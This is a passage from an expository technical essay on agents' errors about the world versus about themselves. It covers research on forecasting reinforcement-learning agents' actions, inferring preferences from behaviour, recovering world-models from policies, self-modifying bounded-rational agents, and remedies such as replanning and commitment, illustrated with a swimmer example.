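| p̂ = 0.5, q̂ = 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The test gives a clear answer for the swimmers in the top two rows. The swimmer with two mild doubts would jump if someone corrected either of them, so its designer can make whichever correction is easier. The swimmer in the bottom row stays if only one belief is corrected. A designer who tested the corrections one at a time might conclude that neither belief mattered, so all four combinations are worth running.

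Qian and colleagues in effect ran half of this test when they gave language-model agents an exact simulator, which helped few of them.

Inserting the real policy is harder than it looks, because the policy then has to respond to simulated observations. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) ran into this problem in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, when they tried to forecast what trained programs would do in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A forecast counted as correct only if it got all of the next five actions right. For MuZero and Thinker, which plan explicitly, they gave the forecaster the program's own plans, which raised its accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%. For two programs without explicit plans, they ran the program inside a learned world-model and gave the forecaster the result. When the world-model was good, this worked even better than providing plans.

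They then made the world-models worse in three ways. They used a much smaller network, which in one example predicted that a box would be pushed through a wall. They cancelled a quarter of the program's actions at random, which their deterministic model couldn't represent. And they displayed the character up to one step away from its true position. These changes generally harmed action forecasts from simulation more than those from plans. Chung and colleagues think the simulated programs met situations unlike any in their training, and so behaved differently than in the real game.

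A poor world-model can therefore make an agent's predictions of its own actions wrong even if the agent has an exact copy of its policy. Log-loss avoids this problem because each action prediction is scored given the real history up to that point. A forecast five steps ahead mixes the two errors. The experiment covered only one game, and the researchers read plans from some programs but simulated others, so part of the difference between the two methods may come from the programs. Neither method showed a clear advantage in forecasting whether the character would reach a marked square.

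### What an observer can infer from choices

Often an observer can see only what the agent does. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of Alice, who is looking for lunch. She sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but eats at a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the donut shop is closer to where she started.

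Alice may have planned to eat at the café without foreseeing that she would give in to temptation, which is an error about herself. She may not have known that the closer branch was open, which is an error about the world. Or she may simply like the farther branch better. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that weights many possible agents in proportion to how likely each would be to take the observed path. The agents differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and amount of random error, and only some foresee their own impatience.

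Human judges who knew that Alice had accurate information and had seen her choose the café twice before rated temptation as the best explanation for her path. Other judges, who had seen no earlier trips and didn't know how well informed she was, more often explained it by a false belief or a preference for that branch. The program ranked the explanations similarly. To separate the errors, an observer could tell Alice which shops are open and watch her next trip. If she goes straight to the closer branch, she probably hadn't known about it. If she heads for the café and stops for a donut again, she has probably misjudged herself.

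In a third test, the agent ate at the donut shop twice and once took a long detour to avoid the donuts and eat at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The judges were too evenly split to show that people reliably make this inference. But a version of the program that assumed the agent was time-consistent inferred that it preferred donuts, and had to treat the detour as a random mistake.

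These inferences depend on assumptions about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner that turns rewards into actions. For any observed behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If Alice chooses donuts, she may want them and plan well, or she may hate them and always choose the action she likes least. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because both descriptions can fit everything she does.

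Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either. Reversing both the rewards and the planner gives a description about as simple as the original. The simplest descriptions include absurd ones, such as an agent that wants only to do exactly what it does. This part of the argument depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it only for "reasonable" languages. They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues make such assumptions by limiting their program to a few familiar biases.

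With suitable assumptions, an observer can at least separate an agent's goals from its beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure to its right. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid's left edge reappears on the right, and so prefers a path that goes left. An observer who assumed the person understood the grid would conclude that they valued the left edge for itself. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each path by the rewards along it plus the value the person expects from its last position. The false belief then affects only the expected value, and they prove that the observer can recover the person's goals if certain conditions hold. But the expected value depends on the person's beliefs about both the grid and what the robot will do next, so the method doesn't show which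 of those beliefs is wrong.

### Reading a world-model from a policy

An agent's actions can reveal its world-model to an observer who already knows its goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue long sequences of goals. The method is to give the agent a series of choices between goals. Suppose the swimmer will make ten crossings and, for each value of k, must choose at the start between "at most k succeed" and "more than k succeed". If it thinks each crossing has a 90% chance of success, it will choose "more than k" up to k = 8 and switch at k = 9. If it thinks the chance is 40%, it will switch at k = 4.

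These bets should reveal q̂ independently of p̂. Both count only the attempts in which the swimmer swims, so doubt about whether it will swim doesn't make either bet more attractive than the other.

For a transition with a true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can pursue in a row, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls below the best possible. For P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. The theorem assumes a finite world whose rules never change, and an agent that sees everything, can get from any situation to any other, and doesn't act at random. An agent that cares only about the next step can act perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities, so its behavior may reveal nothing about them.

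In a test on a small random world with 20 situations and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as n grew, about as the formula predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't see everything. Goals for agents that can't see everything still refer to the hidden situation, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it.

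The main theorem assumes that the agent is competent and so recovers the true environment, which means it can't be used to find serious errors in the agent's world-model. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that assumes only that the agent acts nearly as well as possible given its own beliefs. An observer can then use the same bets to recover those beliefs and compare them with the truth. Recovering a model doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan.

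An agent's behaviour in one environment may also not show what it would do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work. The first succeeds in 40% of patients and the second in 60%. The AI must then choose a treatment for patients who all take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world-models can agree about everything the AI has seen but differ about these patients. With one, the AI expects the first treatment to succeed in 20% of them and the second in 80%. With the other, it expects 80% and 40%. It would therefore choose different treatments depending on its model, and nothing in its record shows which model it has.

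An observer could learn more by watching how the agent responds to changes in its environment. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that if an agent chooses nearly as well as possible under every local change in its environment, its choices reveal an approximate model of the causes that matter to its goal.

### When errors of choice grow

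*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) compares agents that choose imperfectly with agents that know the world imperfectly. At each step, the agents can also replace the policy they will use next. An imperfect optimizer may make choices worth up to ε less than the best one. The damage can grow over time because discounting makes future losses count for less now. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a loss of 1 that starts 44 steps from now counts as less than 0.01 today, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may adopt a new policy that causes it.

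At step t, the loss can reach ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). With these numbers, it can reach 0.1 by step 23 and the maximum of 10 by step 67. An agent that optimizes perfectly but misplaces up to 1% of the probability in each prediction can lose at most 1.65. That is more than the imperfect optimizer can lose at first, but the limit doesn't grow over time, because the agent never adopts a policy that it expects to be worse.

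This resembles, but isn't the same as, the contrast between errors about oneself and errors about the world. The agent with imperfect knowledge does have a faulty world-model, but the imperfect optimizer could have an accurate self-model, predict its own decline, and still accept it. Better self-prediction therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent the decline. These are worst cases in which nobody corrects the agent, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimizer would decline this far.

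### Matching the remedy to the error

Many remedies help with one of the two errors and do nothing for the other, or make it worse.

| Remedy | Errors about the world | Errors about itself | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from situations its plans reach | corrects them | no direct effect | collecting the data may be dangerous |
| Pessimism or short roll-outs | limits the harm from overrated plans | no direct effect | rejects or misses good plans |
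| Retraining on its own play | can correct some | corrects them if it tries every action | changes the behaviour it is learning to predict |
| Predicting its later choices | no effect | corrects them if the self-model is accurate | can make it act too soon, as with the film coupon |
| Trying actions it normally avoids | reveals underrated options | reveals underrated abilities | a single mistake may be fatal |
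| Replanning after each step | corrects them as it goes | lets a naive planner drop its plan | uses more computation |
| Commitment | locks them in | removes the choice it would get wrong | can't respond to news |

Replanning and commitment are opposite remedies. An agent that replans takes one step, looks at the result, and plans again from there. In the rolling-ball example, a one-step error of 1 millimetre could grow to 26 millimetres over ten steps. A planner that measured the ball's position after every step would start each new plan with no accumulated error.

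But replanning also lets a naive planner abandon its plan. The agent that had to write a report planned at first to do it in week 2 and miss a film worth 5, but because it replanned every week, it missed one worth 13 instead. If the agent was wrong about the films and the one in week 2 was really worth 20, keeping to the first plan would make it miss that film, while replanning would still make it miss only the one worth 13.

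The swimmer faces the same trade-off. Staying is worth 0.5. If the swimmer has a 90% chance of crossing if it swims, but swims only half the time after jumping, jumping is worth 0.45. A commitment to jump and swim raises that to 0.9. But if the chance of crossing is only 40%, the same commitment leaves the swimmer with a plan worth 0.4, which is worse than staying.

It can often avoid this by committing only to the choice it would get wrong. Suppose the sea is equally likely to be calm, with a 90% chance of crossing, or rough, with a 40% chance, and the swimmer can tell which from the beach. Without any commitment, it stays every day and earns 0.5. If it commits to jumping and swimming in any sea, it earns 0.65 on average. If it commits only to swimming once it has jumped, it can still jump in calm seas and stay home in rough ones, which earns 0.7 on average.

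This works because the swimmer learns about the sea before it reaches the choice it can't trust itself to make. If it could tell whether the sea was rough only once it was in the water, it would need to be free to turn back just when it was tempted to give up. It could commit to swimming unless the sea was rough, but then someone or something else would have to judge the sea, because a swimmer that wanted to give up might call any sea rough.
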